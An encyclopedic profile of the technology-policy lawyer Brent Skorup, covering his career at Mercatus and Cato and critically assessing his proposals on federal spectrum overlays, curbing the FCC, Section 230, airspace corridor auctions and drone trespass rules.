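# Brent Skorup: Career and Work in Technology Law and Policy

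## Education, posts and public appointments

Brent Skorup is an American lawyer who writes on technology policy. He is best known for proposing that markets decide who uses radio spectrum (the frequencies that carry wireless communication) and the low-altitude airspace that drones and air taxis need. More recently he has written on artificial intelligence, government surveillance and free speech. He is a legal fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, and was previously a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University in Virginia.

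Two federal agencies come up throughout Skorup's work. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting, telephony and non-federal use of spectrum. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and navigable airspace. Valid federal law preempts, or displaces, conflicting state and local laws, but it can be hard to tell where federal authority stops. For example, the FAA oversees navigable airspace, but drones fly low enough to affect property rights, which are a matter of state law, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Brent Skorup* page. Skorup contributes regularly to the project, which belongs to the Federalist Society, a national network of conservative and libertarian lawyers.

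### Education and first posts

Skorup earned a BA in economics at Wheaton College and studied law at George Mason University, where he was articles editor of the *Civil Rights Law Journal*. His official biographies don't give the year of either degree. The only firm date from this early period is 2012, when the journal published his article on civil forfeiture, the seizure of property used in a crime.

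He also worked as a legal clerk at the FCC and for the US House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles communications bills. The Cato Institute's *Brent Skorup* page lists both the wireless bureau and the Office of General Counsel as places he worked within the FCC.

His first research post was as director of research at the Information Economy Project, which the Mercatus Center's *Brent Skorup* page describes as a university research centre in law and economics. Scholars in that field study the incentives and costs that legal rules create. Skorup used this approach throughout his later proposals, many of which start from the observation that an agency or company has little reason to use a resource sparingly when it holds that resource for free.

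### The Mercatus years

Skorup went from the Information Economy Project to Mercatus, where he became a senior research fellow. Mercatus is a non-profit centre whose researchers apply market-oriented economics to public policy. Like Cato, it depends mainly on private donations. The industrialist Charles Koch co-founded Cato in the 1970s, and foundations linked to him have given large sums to Mercatus. Both institutions favoured free markets and limited regulation long before Skorup arrived, and his proposals fit that outlook.

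As a policy research fellow at Mercatus, Skorup wrote long research papers, shorter policy briefs for state and federal lawmakers, and submissions to government agencies, which Mercatus calls public interest comments. In one such comment, he urged the US Department of Transportation to adopt a policy of "airspace markets" for new kinds of aircraft. He also ranked the states by their readiness for drone commerce in scorecards for 2022 and 2023, and gave many radio interviews.

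For the Regulatory Transparency Project, Skorup and Adam Thierer interviewed Ajit Pai about the FCC's work during the COVID-19 pandemic, Senator Mike Lee about drone legislation, and Governor Doug Ducey about technology policy in Arizona. Skorup has also testified as a technology and legal expert at legislative hearings in several states.

### The move to Cato

Skorup moved from Mercatus to Cato between October 2023, when he signed a Mercatus policy brief, and October 2024, when he spoke as a Cato fellow. The Regulatory Transparency Project still listed him at Mercatus in April 2024. If that page was current, he moved within the following six months or so, but such biographies are often out of date. In August 2026 the Federalist Society still listed him as a legal fellow at Cato.

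Cato describes its aim as a public policy based on "individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peaceful international relations". Skorup writes about technology from its Robert A. Levy Center for Constitutional Studies, whose director is the lawyer Thomas Berry. Cato has a separate Technology and Privacy team, which the legal scholar Kevin Frazier joined in February 2026 to work on AI (Cato Institute, 2026).

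Much of that centre's work consists of amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs, which are legal arguments from someone who is not a party to the case. Judges may borrow from them or ignore them. According to *Legal Associate*, a Cato Institute advertisement for a junior post, Cato's lawyers develop the arguments, talk to the lawyers for the party they support, do the research and write the draft. Cato routinely files these briefs in the US Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and state supreme courts.

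Legal fellows are more senior. When Cato advertised for a new one in June 2026, it asked for at least five years' experience. The Cato Institute's *Legal Fellow at Cato* (2026) lists appellate advocacy, constitutional law and public commentary among the skills. The advertisement was for a different vacancy, but it gives a fair idea of the role. A fellow at Mercatus could tell a legislature that a law was wasteful and propose a better one, but that argument is rarely enough in a brief, where the lawyer has to persuade judges that existing law, often the Constitution, already requires the result.

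The two employers' lists of his expertise have no entry in common. The Mercatus Center lists industries: transportation technology, telecommunications, aviation and wireless policy. The Cato Institute lists mostly branches of law: free speech, technology law, regulation, property law and Fourth Amendment protections, which limit government searches and seizures.

His work changed less than that. At Mercatus he had already debated online free speech and Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. He had also discussed the privacy risks of using phones to trace COVID-19 contacts. Since joining Cato he has hosted a three-part podcast on aviation policy for the Federalist Society, opening with Reggie Govan, a former chief counsel of the FAA.

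### Advisory bodies

Skorup has sat on one federal advisory body and at least two in Texas. The federal one is the FCC's Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee, which advises the commission on how to build high-speed internet networks faster. Federal law limits such committees to advice, so members can draft recommendations and model rules, but only the FCC's commissioners can turn them into regulation.

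The Mercatus Center lists Skorup as a member of two Texas Department of Transportation bodies, the Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Task Force and the Urban Air Mobility Advisory Committee. The task force dealt with driverless vehicles and with vehicles that exchange data with each other or with road infrastructure. The committee covered passenger and cargo flight in and around cities, including electric air taxis. The Cato Institute lists only one current appointment, to the Texas Advanced Air Mobility Advisory Committee, which appears to be the successor to the Urban Air Mobility Advisory Committee.

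These bodies can recommend changes to Texas law, for instance on landing sites, land use or the testing of driverless cars, but only the legislature or a state agency with rulemaking power can make them. Even if Texas adopted every recommendation, the FAA would still decide whether an air taxi is safe to carry passengers and how it must fly in navigable airspace. As a member, Skorup could advise the state on subjects he was writing about at the time.

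### Citations by courts and other institutions

Skorup's biographies also say, between them, that his research has been cited by the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, a dissenting opinion in the Illinois Supreme Court, the White House, the FCC and the American Law Institute. Both court citations are to the 2012 article *Ensuring Eighth Amendment Protection From Excessive Fines in Civil Asset Forfeiture Cases*, and neither concerns technology.

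Civil forfeiture lets a government take property involved in a crime, even if the owner has not been convicted. The case is formally against the property itself (*in rem*), whereas criminal forfeiture is against a person (*in personam*) and forms part of the sentence. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In 1993 the US Supreme Court held that this limit can apply to civil forfeitures that serve partly as punishment, but it left lower courts to decide when a forfeiture is excessive. Some judges looked at how closely the property was tied to the crime (instrumentality), others compared its value with the gravity of the offence (proportionality), and some combined the two.

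The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took up the question in *Commonwealth v. 1997 Chevrolet* (2017). A woman's adult son had sold marijuana from her house and her vehicle, and prosecutors sought to forfeit both. They compared the owner's $54,000 appraisal of the house, which they thought was somewhat high, with the maximum fines for the son's crimes, which came to $105,000 for seven proven sales at $15,000 each. They argued that the forfeiture was therefore not excessive. The owner replied that her son had paid no fine and had served only house arrest, and that the court should weigh her own blame as well as his.

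The court cited Skorup twice. The first citation supports a passage on the deodand, an old English rule under which an object that had directly caused a death went to the crown. The second concerns the legal test. Skorup had argued that a court looking only at proportionality treats the case as the punishment of a person, even though the procedure never requires that person to be guilty. It requires only "a guilty res" (Latin for "thing"), in the words the court quoted. The court went on to hold that prosecutors must show that the property was an instrumentality of the crime before a judge considers proportionality.

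The court made substantive use of his article, quoting it in the reasoning that led to the holding. But the article was one of many sources, and the court relied more on the history of forfeiture and on earlier decisions, including those of the US Supreme Court. Skorup's argument reached the court through a law journal, while eleven organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania and the Institute for Justice, filed as amici in support of the owner.

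The second citation is in the Illinois Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Hartrich v. 2010 Harley-Davidson* (2018). Police had seized a three-wheeled motorcycle after the owner's husband, drunk and without a licence, drove the couple home from a bar about 12 blocks away. Five justices upheld the forfeiture, in part because the owner, who had paid $35,000 for the motorcycle, offered no evidence of its value at the time of the hearing.

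Chief Justice Karmeier, one of two dissenters, objected that the majority had relied on a standard from a criminal forfeiture case. He cited Skorup's article to show that courts had used at least two other approaches in civil forfeiture cases. One was a hybrid of instrumentality and proportionality, which Illinois itself had adopted in 1994.

The remaining claims are harder to assess. The Mercatus Center says the White House and the FCC have cited him, but it identifies neither the documents nor the works cited, and Cato's biography omits both claims. By June 2026 the Federalist Society had added the American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law of Property as another source citing him, again without naming the section or the work cited. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and its Restatements organize the rules of judge-made law. Courts often follow them,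 but a Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. The society notes that speakers usually supply their own biographies and that it does not edit them.

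## Spectrum and communications law

The FCC assigns radio frequencies only to non-federal users, such as companies and state and local governments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, manages the frequencies that federal agencies use, under authority that the 1934 Communications Act gave the president. The FCC and the NTIA informally agree on which bands count as federal.

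For most of the twentieth century, officials gave away frequencies to the private users and federal agencies they thought most deserving. They usually justified this by saying that spectrum is scarce. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase replied that nearly everything is scarce, and that Americans normally use prices to allocate scarce goods. Congress accepted this argument for private users in 1993, when it authorised the FCC to auction licences, but federal agencies still don't bid for their frequencies. Skorup's main papers on spectrum are about this difference between private and federal users.

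### Federal spectrum without a price

In *Reclaiming Federal Spectrum* (2013), an article in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, Skorup estimated that the federal government held, exclusively or shared with others, about 1,500 megahertz (MHz) of the spectrum between 300 MHz and 3 gigahertz. That is more than half of what engineers call "beachfront" spectrum, where signals travel far and pass through walls. Agencies paid the NTIA $122 a year for each assignment, regardless of its auction value. At that price, extra spectrum costs an agency less than a more efficient radio. Agencies also can't profit from giving up spectrum, because federal law generally requires them to hand any payment to the Treasury.

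Skorup's evidence of waste comes largely from a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress. One agency told the auditors that half its assignment records for the Detroit area were wrong. Another agency found that one department was not using a quarter of its assignments. In one case a forgotten federal transmitter ran for years, until a company that had bought the frequency at auction complained of interference. These examples are good evidence of careless management, but they don't show how much spectrum the agencies could spare, which Skorup concedes nobody can know without prices.

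The NTIA is not well placed to press the agencies either. Morris (2016) pointed out in a Brookings Institution paper that the NTIA gets a significant part of its funding from charges on the agencies it oversees.

In 2013 Skorup favoured an independent commission with the power to move federal agencies off their frequencies and sell the spectrum. It would be modelled on the commission that Congress created in 1988 to close military bases, which spared members from voting on each unpopular closure. He made the same case that winter in *Getting Away from Gosplan*, an article in Cato's magazine *Regulation*. In the long run he wanted a federal body to own the government's spectrum and charge agencies rent. Britain already charged its public bodies such fees, but it also raised the Ministry of Defence's budget to cover them, which weakens the incentive to use less spectrum.

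### The overlay licence

In *Sweeten the Deal* (2016), published in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, Skorup proposed a remedy that relied more on payment, in which the FCC would auction overlay licences to bands that federal agencies still occupy. He credited the proposal to Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner.

Mobile carriers would be the most likely bidders. They would pay less than they would for an empty band because they could not use all of it immediately. The winner could start using any idle frequencies in the band right away. It could also use the occupied ones if it did not interfere with the agency, and only the winner could bargain with the agency over them. Skorup compares this to buying a city block where a few tenants have unexpired leases. The agency might agree to move to another band, install better equipment, accept some interference or shut the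 system down. It could also refuse, but it would have to leave the band after a fixed deadline.

In a hypothetical example, a carrier buys a 15-year overlay licence to a band that will earn it $100 million a year once the band is clear. The agency using the band must leave after five years, and the carrier must then pay $150 million to replace the agency's radio system. If the agency leaves after one year instead, the carrier gains four more years of use, worth $400 million, so it would pay up to $550 million, including the replacement cost. If hurrying adds $50 million to the agency's costs, the agency needs at least $200 million. Any price between $200 million and $550 million leaves both sides better off. At $300 million, ignoring interest, the agency comes out $100 million ahead and the carrier $250 million ahead.

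Without the deadline, the carrier would get no access unless it made a deal, so the agency could hold out for almost $1.4 billion, the value of the remaining 14 years. Skorup wrote in 2013 that holdouts were not a significant problem with overlays, but three years later he argued that federal agencies would probably need a deadline. He cited research on an earlier auction in which state government systems moved much more slowly when they could stay indefinitely.

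The plan also requires Congress to change the law. Agencies can already recover moving costs from auction proceeds, but in the illustration they could not keep the extra $100 million. Some economists doubt that agencies would gain even if they could keep the money, because Congress might cut their budgets by the same amount. In response, Skorup cites the Navy's sale of two Marine Corps bases for $850 million. He found no evidence that Congress reduced the Navy's funding as a result, though he admits that there is little research on such land sales.

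His best precedent is the FCC's auction of Personal Communications Service (PCS) licences, which began in 1995. Utilities, railways and local governments were running thousands of microwave links in the band. Most could refuse to negotiate for two years, then had to bargain in good faith for a third, while emergency services had five years in total. The auction drew $7.7 billion in bids. By January 1998 more than half the links had moved, and the widespread disruption that emergency services had predicted did not happen. But the payments for early moves are not public, so it is hard to tell how much the bargaining achieved.

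No federal agency had ever taken part in such a scheme. In 2013 Skorup had presented the 2006 AWS-1 auction as a case of overlay licences moving federal users, but he corrected this in a 2016 article, explaining that only the non-federal half of the spectrum had overlays. The federal agencies had deadlines and got their costs back, and 95% of their systems had moved by 2011. Skorup presumes that direct payments would have moved them faster still. The case could equally suggest that agencies move mainly because of a firm deadline.

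A later auction tested the value of paying for speed. The FCC sold part of the "C-band" for about $81 billion in 2021 and had the winners pay satellite operators up to $9.7 billion for leaving early. The operators finished moving out in 2023, more than two years before the final deadline. However, the FCC set these payments itself, and the deal left out some of those it affected. Airlines and the FAA feared that the new signals would disturb aircraft altimeters in a nearby band, and in January 2022 wireless carriers held back service around airports.

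### Security and sharing

Money doesn't fully answer the defence agencies' objection. A radar's frequency affects its range and what it can detect, so there may be no suitable band to move to. The officials who negotiate a sale may also have left by the time it weakens a military system. Skorup relies on the false alarm over PCS, but that concerned microwave links between fixed points, which are much easier to replace than a warship's radar. Secrecy is also an obstacle, since a bidder can't easily value a band without knowing what is in it. Skorup expects former officials to help with this, as when T-Mobile hired a former general to deal with agencies after the 2006 auction.

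Sharing spectrum is the main alternative to moving federal agencies out of it. In 2012 a council of presidential advisers recommended dynamic sharing, in which commercial devices avoid interfering with federal signals by detecting them or consulting a database. Skorup thought this would take decades. He pointed to the "white spaces" between television channels, where the FCC had permitted sharing in 2008. Seven years later only about 600 devices were using them, though some 240 MHz was available.

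Defenders of open access can point to a much bigger success in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which run on unlicensed spectrum that anyone with an approved device may use without buying a licence. An auction would favour a national carrier, because the millions of households and small firms that benefit from unlicensed spectrum can't easily join together to bid. In *Breaking the Logjam*, a paper for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, Feld and Rose proposed opening federal bands through secondary markets. Feld suggested leasing spare federal capacity in real time through auctions like those for online advertising, with a database to prevent interference, according to NextTV's *Public Knowledge's Feld Argues for Zero-Based Spectrum Budgets*. Agencies would not have to leave their bands, and the Treasury would collect the revenue.

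Spectrum sharing has gone better since 2016 than Skorup expected. Commercial service began in 2020 in the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, a band around 3.5 GHz where automated systems keep users from interfering with Navy radar. Companies paid about $4.6 billion for priority licences, and operators have installed hundreds of thousands of transmitters. The service did not take decades to deploy, but its power limits make it less useful for covering large areas, so it doesn't refute his preference for cleared bands. In a later comment to the NTIA, filed through the Mercatus Center, Skorup acknowledged that static sharing, in which users keep to fixed areas or frequencies, worked "fairly well compared to dynamic sharing".

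The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also recommended overlays in *Building on Uncle Sam's "Beachfront" Spectrum* (2023), and Berry, Hazlett and colleagues proposed to the NTIA a version for federal bands. Congress has kept to the older method. It let the FCC's general auction authority lapse in March 2023, then restored it in July 2025 and ordered the sale of at least 800 MHz, much of it from federal bands. Agencies still cannot sell their frequencies for their own benefit. Congress also excluded from the new auctions two bands that the military relies on, 3.1–3.45 GHz and 7.4–8.4 GHz.

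### The case against the FCC

Skorup would go beyond spectrum reform and take away most of the FCC's powers. In *Who Needs the FCC?* (2016), an essay for the quarterly *National Affairs*, he traced the agency's failings to its duty to serve "the public interest". Nearly 100 legal provisions direct or authorise the FCC to apply that standard, and three of its five commissioners can decide what it means. In 1930 the first general counsel of the FCC's predecessor likened the standard to telling a radio czar to "do the best he can".

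Most of Skorup's evidence concerns past delays by the FCC. The agency stopped licensing new television stations from 1948 to 1952, which left most small cities with a single station. It also took three years to rule on a 1951 application involving an early cable system. Once cable threatened local broadcasters, the FCC restricted cable to protect them. In 1970, to protect cable, it barred telephone companies from offering television.

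Skorup is less convincing about LightSquared, which spent billions of dollars converting satellite spectrum to mobile broadband. He writes that the FCC withdrew crucial permissions "under intense political pressure" and so bankrupted the company. He leaves out that tests had found interference with GPS receivers. Somebody would have had to settle that dispute even if companies owned their frequencies outright.

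Skorup and Adam Thierer, a Mercatus colleague, had already offered an explanation for such favouritism in *A History of Cronyism and Capture in the Information Technology Sector* (2013), published in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*. They draw on the economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to "capture" their regulators. A few companies stand to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while each customer loses too little to fight it. They also describe pressure in the other direction, when politicians extract money or favours by threatening harmful rules. Their case studies include the Bell telephone monopoly, local cable franchises and state tax breaks for firms such as Apple and Amazon. They recommend auctions, vouchers, expiry dates for regulations and tighter limits on the powers that Congress delegates.

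Regulatory capture explains the cable rules well, but it poorly explains rules that the regulated industry fights in court, as broadband companies did over net neutrality.

Skorup and Thierer also opposed a proposal by the law professor Tim Wu to break up communications companies preemptively. In *The Master Switch*, Wu had called for separating the firms that create information, those that carry it and those that control the devices or services people use to reach it. He feared that a network owner with its own films or news would disadvantage its rivals. In *Uncreative Destruction*, an article in the *Federal Communications Law Journal*, Skorup and Thierer (2013) replied that such vertical integration often benefits consumers and that information markets were largely competitive. Wu's worry is more plausible where a town has only one or two broadband providers. The biggest later test favored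 Skorup and Thierer's position in court, where the government failed to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018. AT&T spun off the media business four years later, so the benefits of combining the two can't have been overwhelming.

Skorup would have Congress fund local journalism and children's programming directly instead of relying on the FCC's broad powers. He would leave mergers to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which judge their effect on competition. He would give poor households vouchers for internet access or devices in place of the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and broadband service through charges on telecommunications companies. The fund grew from $2.3 billion in 1998 to more than $8 billion in 2014. Skorup cites an estimate by Scott Wallsten and Thomas Hazlett that each additional household it connected to the telephone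 cost over $100,000. That is a strong objection to telephone subsidies, but a voucher would be little help to a rural family with no network nearby. The Supreme Court upheld the fund's financing in June 2025, rejecting a claim that Congress had delegated too much power.

A later FCC merger review supports Skorup's argument. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes. Skorup had objected to "voluntary" concessions of this kind under a Democratic chairman. Others have made arguments similar to his wider one. Jamison, in *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission*, contends that the FCC has outlived the conditions that justified it, and The Regulatory Review's *Congress Should Eliminate the FCC's Public Interest Authority* (2025) criticises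 the same standard that Skorup did.

### Common carriage and net neutrality

In *The FCC and Quasi-Common Carriage*, published in the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology*, Skorup and Kane (2017) argued that the FCC had lasted by moving from economic goals to social ones. Its survival needs explaining if competition has replaced the old monopolies. Congress abolished two comparable regulators, the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission. Joseph Kane was then a graduate research fellow at Mercatus.

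Common carriage is a duty to serve all customers on similar terms. A telephone company with this duty does not choose what its customers may say, whereas a broadcaster chooses its programmes. Skorup and Kane use "quasi-common carrier" for a company that controls only some of what it transmits. Cable companies, for example, select most of their channels but must also carry local broadcasters and give access to community groups. Skorup and Kane think this confusion between the two categories lets the FCC use whichever precedent justifies its next rule.

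They show convincingly that the telephone monopoly had collapsed. The traditional local companies had over 140 million residential customers in 2000 and fewer than 40 million in 2015. But their evidence that the FCC grew is mixed. Its budget rose from $134 million in 1993 to a requested $358 million for 2017, not adjusted for inflation, while its staff fell from 1,700 to 1,650.

Skorup and Kane's main example is net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block, slow or favour particular websites and services. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a common-carrier service to enforce it. They object that the FCC called providers "gatekeepers" without examining whether those providers had the market power to raise prices.

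Supporters of the rules reply that a provider can have market power over online services even when households have a choice of providers, because a video service can reach a household only through the provider it has chosen. Switching providers is a nuisance, and customers may not know whether the provider or the website is causing a slow connection. Antitrust cases also tend to come after the damage, which may be too late for a small company. The Consumer Federation of America's *Pragmatic, Progressive* (2020) argues that antitrust law and weak FTC oversight cannot secure non-discrimination online.

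The FCC repealed the rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down, holding that broadband is an "information service" that the FCC may not regulate as a common carrier. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Skorup and Kane had expected the FCC's powers to keep growing unless Congress and the courts became more sceptical, and the courts did. Providers did not begin blocking websites on a large scale after the 2017 repeal, which supports Skorup's view. However, California and some other states had passed their own rules, so the country never really went without such rules.

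### Publisher liability and Section 230

Skorup and Jennifer Huddleston wrote "The Erosion of Publisher Liability in American Law, Section 230, and the Future of Online Curation", which the *Oklahoma Law Review* published in 2020. They argue that courts had been loosening publishers' liability for decades before Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, while critics often describe the law as an extraordinary gift to internet companies.

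Under the old common law, a newspaper that printed a defamatory statement was as responsible as the person who made it. A bookseller was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. Starting in the 1930s, some courts excused newspapers that had unknowingly reprinted a false story from a reputable news agency. In 1964 the Supreme Court required public officials to prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and in 1974 it ruled that private citizens must prove some fault.

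The trend was not uniform, though. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. Congress passed Section 230 largely to undo that decision. The statute also went further than the earlier cases. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects a website even after someone tells the site that a post is defamatory, whereas a bookseller given the same warning could be liable. Courts might well have arrived at a rule based on notice if Congress had not acted. Skorup and Huddleston's history makes Section 230 look less like a break with the past, but it does not justify the full breadth of the protection.

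Courts and Congress have since narrowed Section 230's protection slightly. In August 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against TikTok over a video of a dangerous challenge that its algorithm had recommended to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. The court reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech and that Section 230 covers only other people's speech. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has required platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, intimate images posted without consent.

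## Drones, airspace and automated vehicles

Navigable airspace for ordinary aeroplanes generally starts at least 500 feet above the ground, except near airports. Small commercial drones usually fly below 400 feet, where the FAA's authority meets the rights of landowners. In 2015 William Meredith of Kentucky shot down a neighbour's drone after it crossed his property line, and police arrested him. A judge dismissed the charge because the drone had invaded his privacy, but the ruling did little to settle who controls the air above a back garden.

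In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court rejected the old legal maxim that ownership of land extends indefinitely upwards, but held that landowners own at least the airspace they "can occupy or use in connection with the land". It did not say how high that airspace goes. Military planes had flown so low over the Causbys' farm in North Carolina that the noise killed nearly 150 chickens. The Court held that such flights could amount to a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires payment. In 1962 it added that flights can amount to a taking even when the planes stay within navigable airspace.

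Federal officials say their authority extends much lower. In 2020 they told government auditors that navigable airspace for drones begins at zero feet, or "the blades of grass". Yet at least 19 states have laws claiming sovereignty over their airspace, as Skorup points out in *Drones, Airspace Design, and Aerial Law in States and Cities* (*Akron Law Review*, 2022).

### Auctioning air corridors

Skorup first addressed higher airspace, which is less disputed than lower airspace. In *Auctioning Airspace* (2019), published in the *North Carolina Journal of Law & Technology*, he proposed a market for the airspace between 200 and 5,000 feet. The proposal was meant for air taxis, small aircraft that take off and land vertically at sites called vertiports.

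The airspace would stay publicly owned. The FAA would mark out corridors, for example from a business district to the main airport, and auction exclusive, fixed-term licences to use them. Each holder would choose its own flight paths, speeds, landing sites and traffic software, and could sell or sublet its rights. The FAA would still test the aircraft and could set the minimum distance between them.

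Skorup suggests tracts somewhat larger than a census tract, which in a city is about the size of a neighbourhood, and smaller tracts where traffic is heaviest. One licence for a whole city would create a monopoly. Tracts as small as census blocks, of which there are more than 11 million, would overwhelm the auction and leave operators with too many tracts to combine. He would also stack licences by altitude, "like a layer cake", so rivals could fly the same route.

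Skorup's proposal to auction low-altitude airspace draws mostly on spectrum auctions, which also sell exclusive rights by area and let the buyer decide how to use them. He argues that this airspace is more like spectrum than like a road, because the public has no long habit of using it and nobody can use it without expensive equipment. He thinks the FAA may already have the legal power to hold such auctions, though a new law would help. He also thinks some effort should go into compensating existing users, such as helicopter tour companies.

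The FAA and NASA instead planned for operators to share the airspace and exchange flight plans through an unmanned traffic management system, or UTM. Skorup calls this a "regulated commons". He expects the first companies to occupy the most profitable routes and then lobby against newcomers, which he calls "route squatting".

Suppose an operator earns $2 million a year on an airport route, and a newcomer with faster aircraft could earn $3 million in the same corridor. Under shared access, the first operator gains nothing by making room. If it holds a licence it can sublet, any annual rent between $2 million and $3 million leaves both companies better off. The deal could still fail if the newcomer would also compete with the operator on other routes, because letting the newcomer in would cost the operator more than $2 million.

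Skorup's evidence comes mainly from airports, where airlines hoard take-off and landing slots and run unprofitable flights to keep them. In 1968 small private aircraft made up nearly a third of New York's peak traffic. After the local authorities raised the minimum landing fee for small aircraft by $25, private traffic at peak times fell by over 30%, and the share of aircraft delayed by half an hour or more fell from 17% to about 8%. This is good evidence for charging a price, but New York charged a toll and did not give anyone an exclusive route.

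He also cites research finding that delays fall as an airline gains market power, because a dominant airline bears more of the cost of the congestion it causes. But a dominant airline can also charge higher fares, so passengers might end up paying for the shorter delays.

Skorup wants auctions to start early because established users resist them later. The Bush administration proposed auctioning a few slots at New York's airports in 2008, but Senator Chuck Schumer called the plan a "goofy, harebrained scheme", and the next administration dropped it. Skorup (2020) conceded on the blog Technology Liberation Front that it may be too late for route markets among traditional airlines.

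The proposal soon drew some attention. Marginal Revolution's *Coasean Skies* (2018) called a draft "a very good new paper". The blog's two authors, though, are economists at Skorup's university, and he thanks one of them for comments. An FAA advisory committee included airspace auctions in a 2018 report on ways to fund drone regulation, and Congress told its auditors to study the committee's recommendations.

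In *Federal Advanced Air Mobility and Unmanned Aerial Systems Policy* (2023), a brief for the Mercatus Center, Skorup explained the "airspace markets" that he also urged on the US Department of Transportation. Under his proposal, Congress would tell the FAA and the FCC to study these markets, in which buyers of air corridors would pay up front or through royalties. The money would help fund air traffic management.

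The brief cites simulations by two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that giving priority by cost of delay did better than other methods on some measures. However, they studied how to manage congestion among aircraft sharing the same airspace, rather than the sale of a corridor for years. Maheshwari, Mendoza and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility*, likewise designed a market that allocates limited airspace on demand. Both papers support using prices, but neither approach requires the exclusive licences that Skorup wants.

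### The discussion with Eli Dourado

The economist Eli Dourado, a former Mercatus colleague, had been arguing with Skorup about airspace auctions for four or five years when they debated the subject on a podcast in September 2019. The transcript, Technology Policy Institute's *Brent Skorup and Eli Dourado on Airspace Auctions and Supersonic Aviation* (2019), shows them agreeing that the existing air traffic system was far too hard to update, that slot hoarding at airports was a real problem, and that removing the pilot would make air taxis cheaper.

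Dourado objected that a flight may cross several tracts and each owner could hold out for a high price. Skorup gives much the same reason in his own article for why courts and legislatures stopped landowners from excluding high-altitude flights. A continuous corridor between two vertiports would avoid the problem for a regular shuttle, but not for a charter flight that might go anywhere.

Dourado preferred open airspace with rules of the road, plus tolls where it became congested. He did not see how anyone could squat on a route, since aircraft in shared airspace have to give way to each other. Skorup replied that only the requirement to share terminals keeps airlines from squatting on routes. Dourado would auction or tax airport slots, and if necessary tax the use of vertiports too. Dourado's case is stronger on this point, because Skorup's best examples of hoarding involve places to land,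 which are much scarcer than the air between them.

Vertiports also weaken Skorup's response to concerns about monopoly. Stacked corridors let several companies fly the same route, but they do little for competition if one company owns the only landing site downtown. In his 2023 brief, Skorup favours private vertiports and notes that only about 1% of heliports are open to the public.

Dourado accused Skorup of making drone traffic management (UTM) sound too centralised. Dourado compared it to the internet, where independent networks exchange data under common rules and can each upgrade their own technology. Skorup answered that every participant in a shared system can block changes to it, and that failures matter more in the air than online, where "you drop packets". Licensed corridors would let each company run its own system, but the companies would still need some common rules for places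 where corridors cross and for emergencies in which an aircraft has to leave its route.

They differed most sharply on local government. Dourado wanted it kept out of regulating low-altitude airspace because residents would object to drones even more than to new housing. He also thought federal law preempted nearly all state and local airspace rules. Skorup called that the federal government's view and set out the case against it in his next article.

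### Drone highways and trespass

In 2019 Skorup thought open access might suit drones below 200 feet. By 2022 he wanted state and federal authorities to lease the air above public roads to drone operators. He argued that this would avoid most landowner lawsuits because the public already owns these routes or has a right to use them for transport. The United States has more than 8 million lane miles of public roads.

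A 1961 amendment to federal highway law let states allow other uses of the space above highways, and many began leasing it in the 1970s and 1980s. They must charge fair market value where federal highway money helped buy the land. Skorup suggests long leases modelled on ten-year spectrum licences, with perhaps three drone routes at different heights above each road.

But the rules vary by state. Oregon lets local governments lease airspace even where they hold only an easement, a right to use someone else's land. Illinois lets a municipality lease it only to the owner of the land. Neighbours might also sue over noise, since some state courts award compensation for aircraft noise even when the planes fly over adjacent property.

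Skorup would divide drone regulation between federal, state and local governments roughly as the United States does for mobile phone networks, where the FCC approves the equipment and local governments decide where masts go. The FAA would certify drones and traffic systems and approve areas for flight, while states and cities would lay out the routes. But the FCC can override local rules that effectively prohibit a phone service, and the FAA would probably need a similar power to prevent a single suburb from blocking a delivery route.

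Skorup wants courts to presume that a drone flying below 200 feet over private land is trespassing and causing a nuisance. He says most small drones are fairly quiet above that height. He also notes that builders generally don't have to notify the FAA of structures under 200 feet, which suggests that federal concern about aviation safety is weaker at those heights.

Skorup would presume a nuisance when drones fly between 100 and 200 feet, but his evidence on noise does not fit that presumption. He cites Google's Wing delivery service in Virginia, where drones cruise at that height and local mayors had heard no major complaints.

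The drone industry objects to such limits. Writing on behalf of the industry's trade association, Shtofman (2023) argued in *Planning for Progress* that one state bill restricting low flights was preempted and amounted to a ban on drones. The bill's sponsors removed the restriction. Leasing the air above roads would give operators another route, but drones would then fly over drivers and pedestrians. Skorup admits that the risk to people below is "not negligible". He relies on FAA certification and insurance to control it, and supposes that the drones would be less dangerous than other routine uses of a road.

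### The state drone scorecards

Skorup and Connor Haaland first ranked the 50 states by their readiness for commercial drones in March 2020. That month they also called for local reforms in a commentary, *When It Comes to Drones, Who Owns Our Backyard Airspace?* They published a second ranking in January 2021, and Skorup wrote the 2022 and 2023 editions alone.

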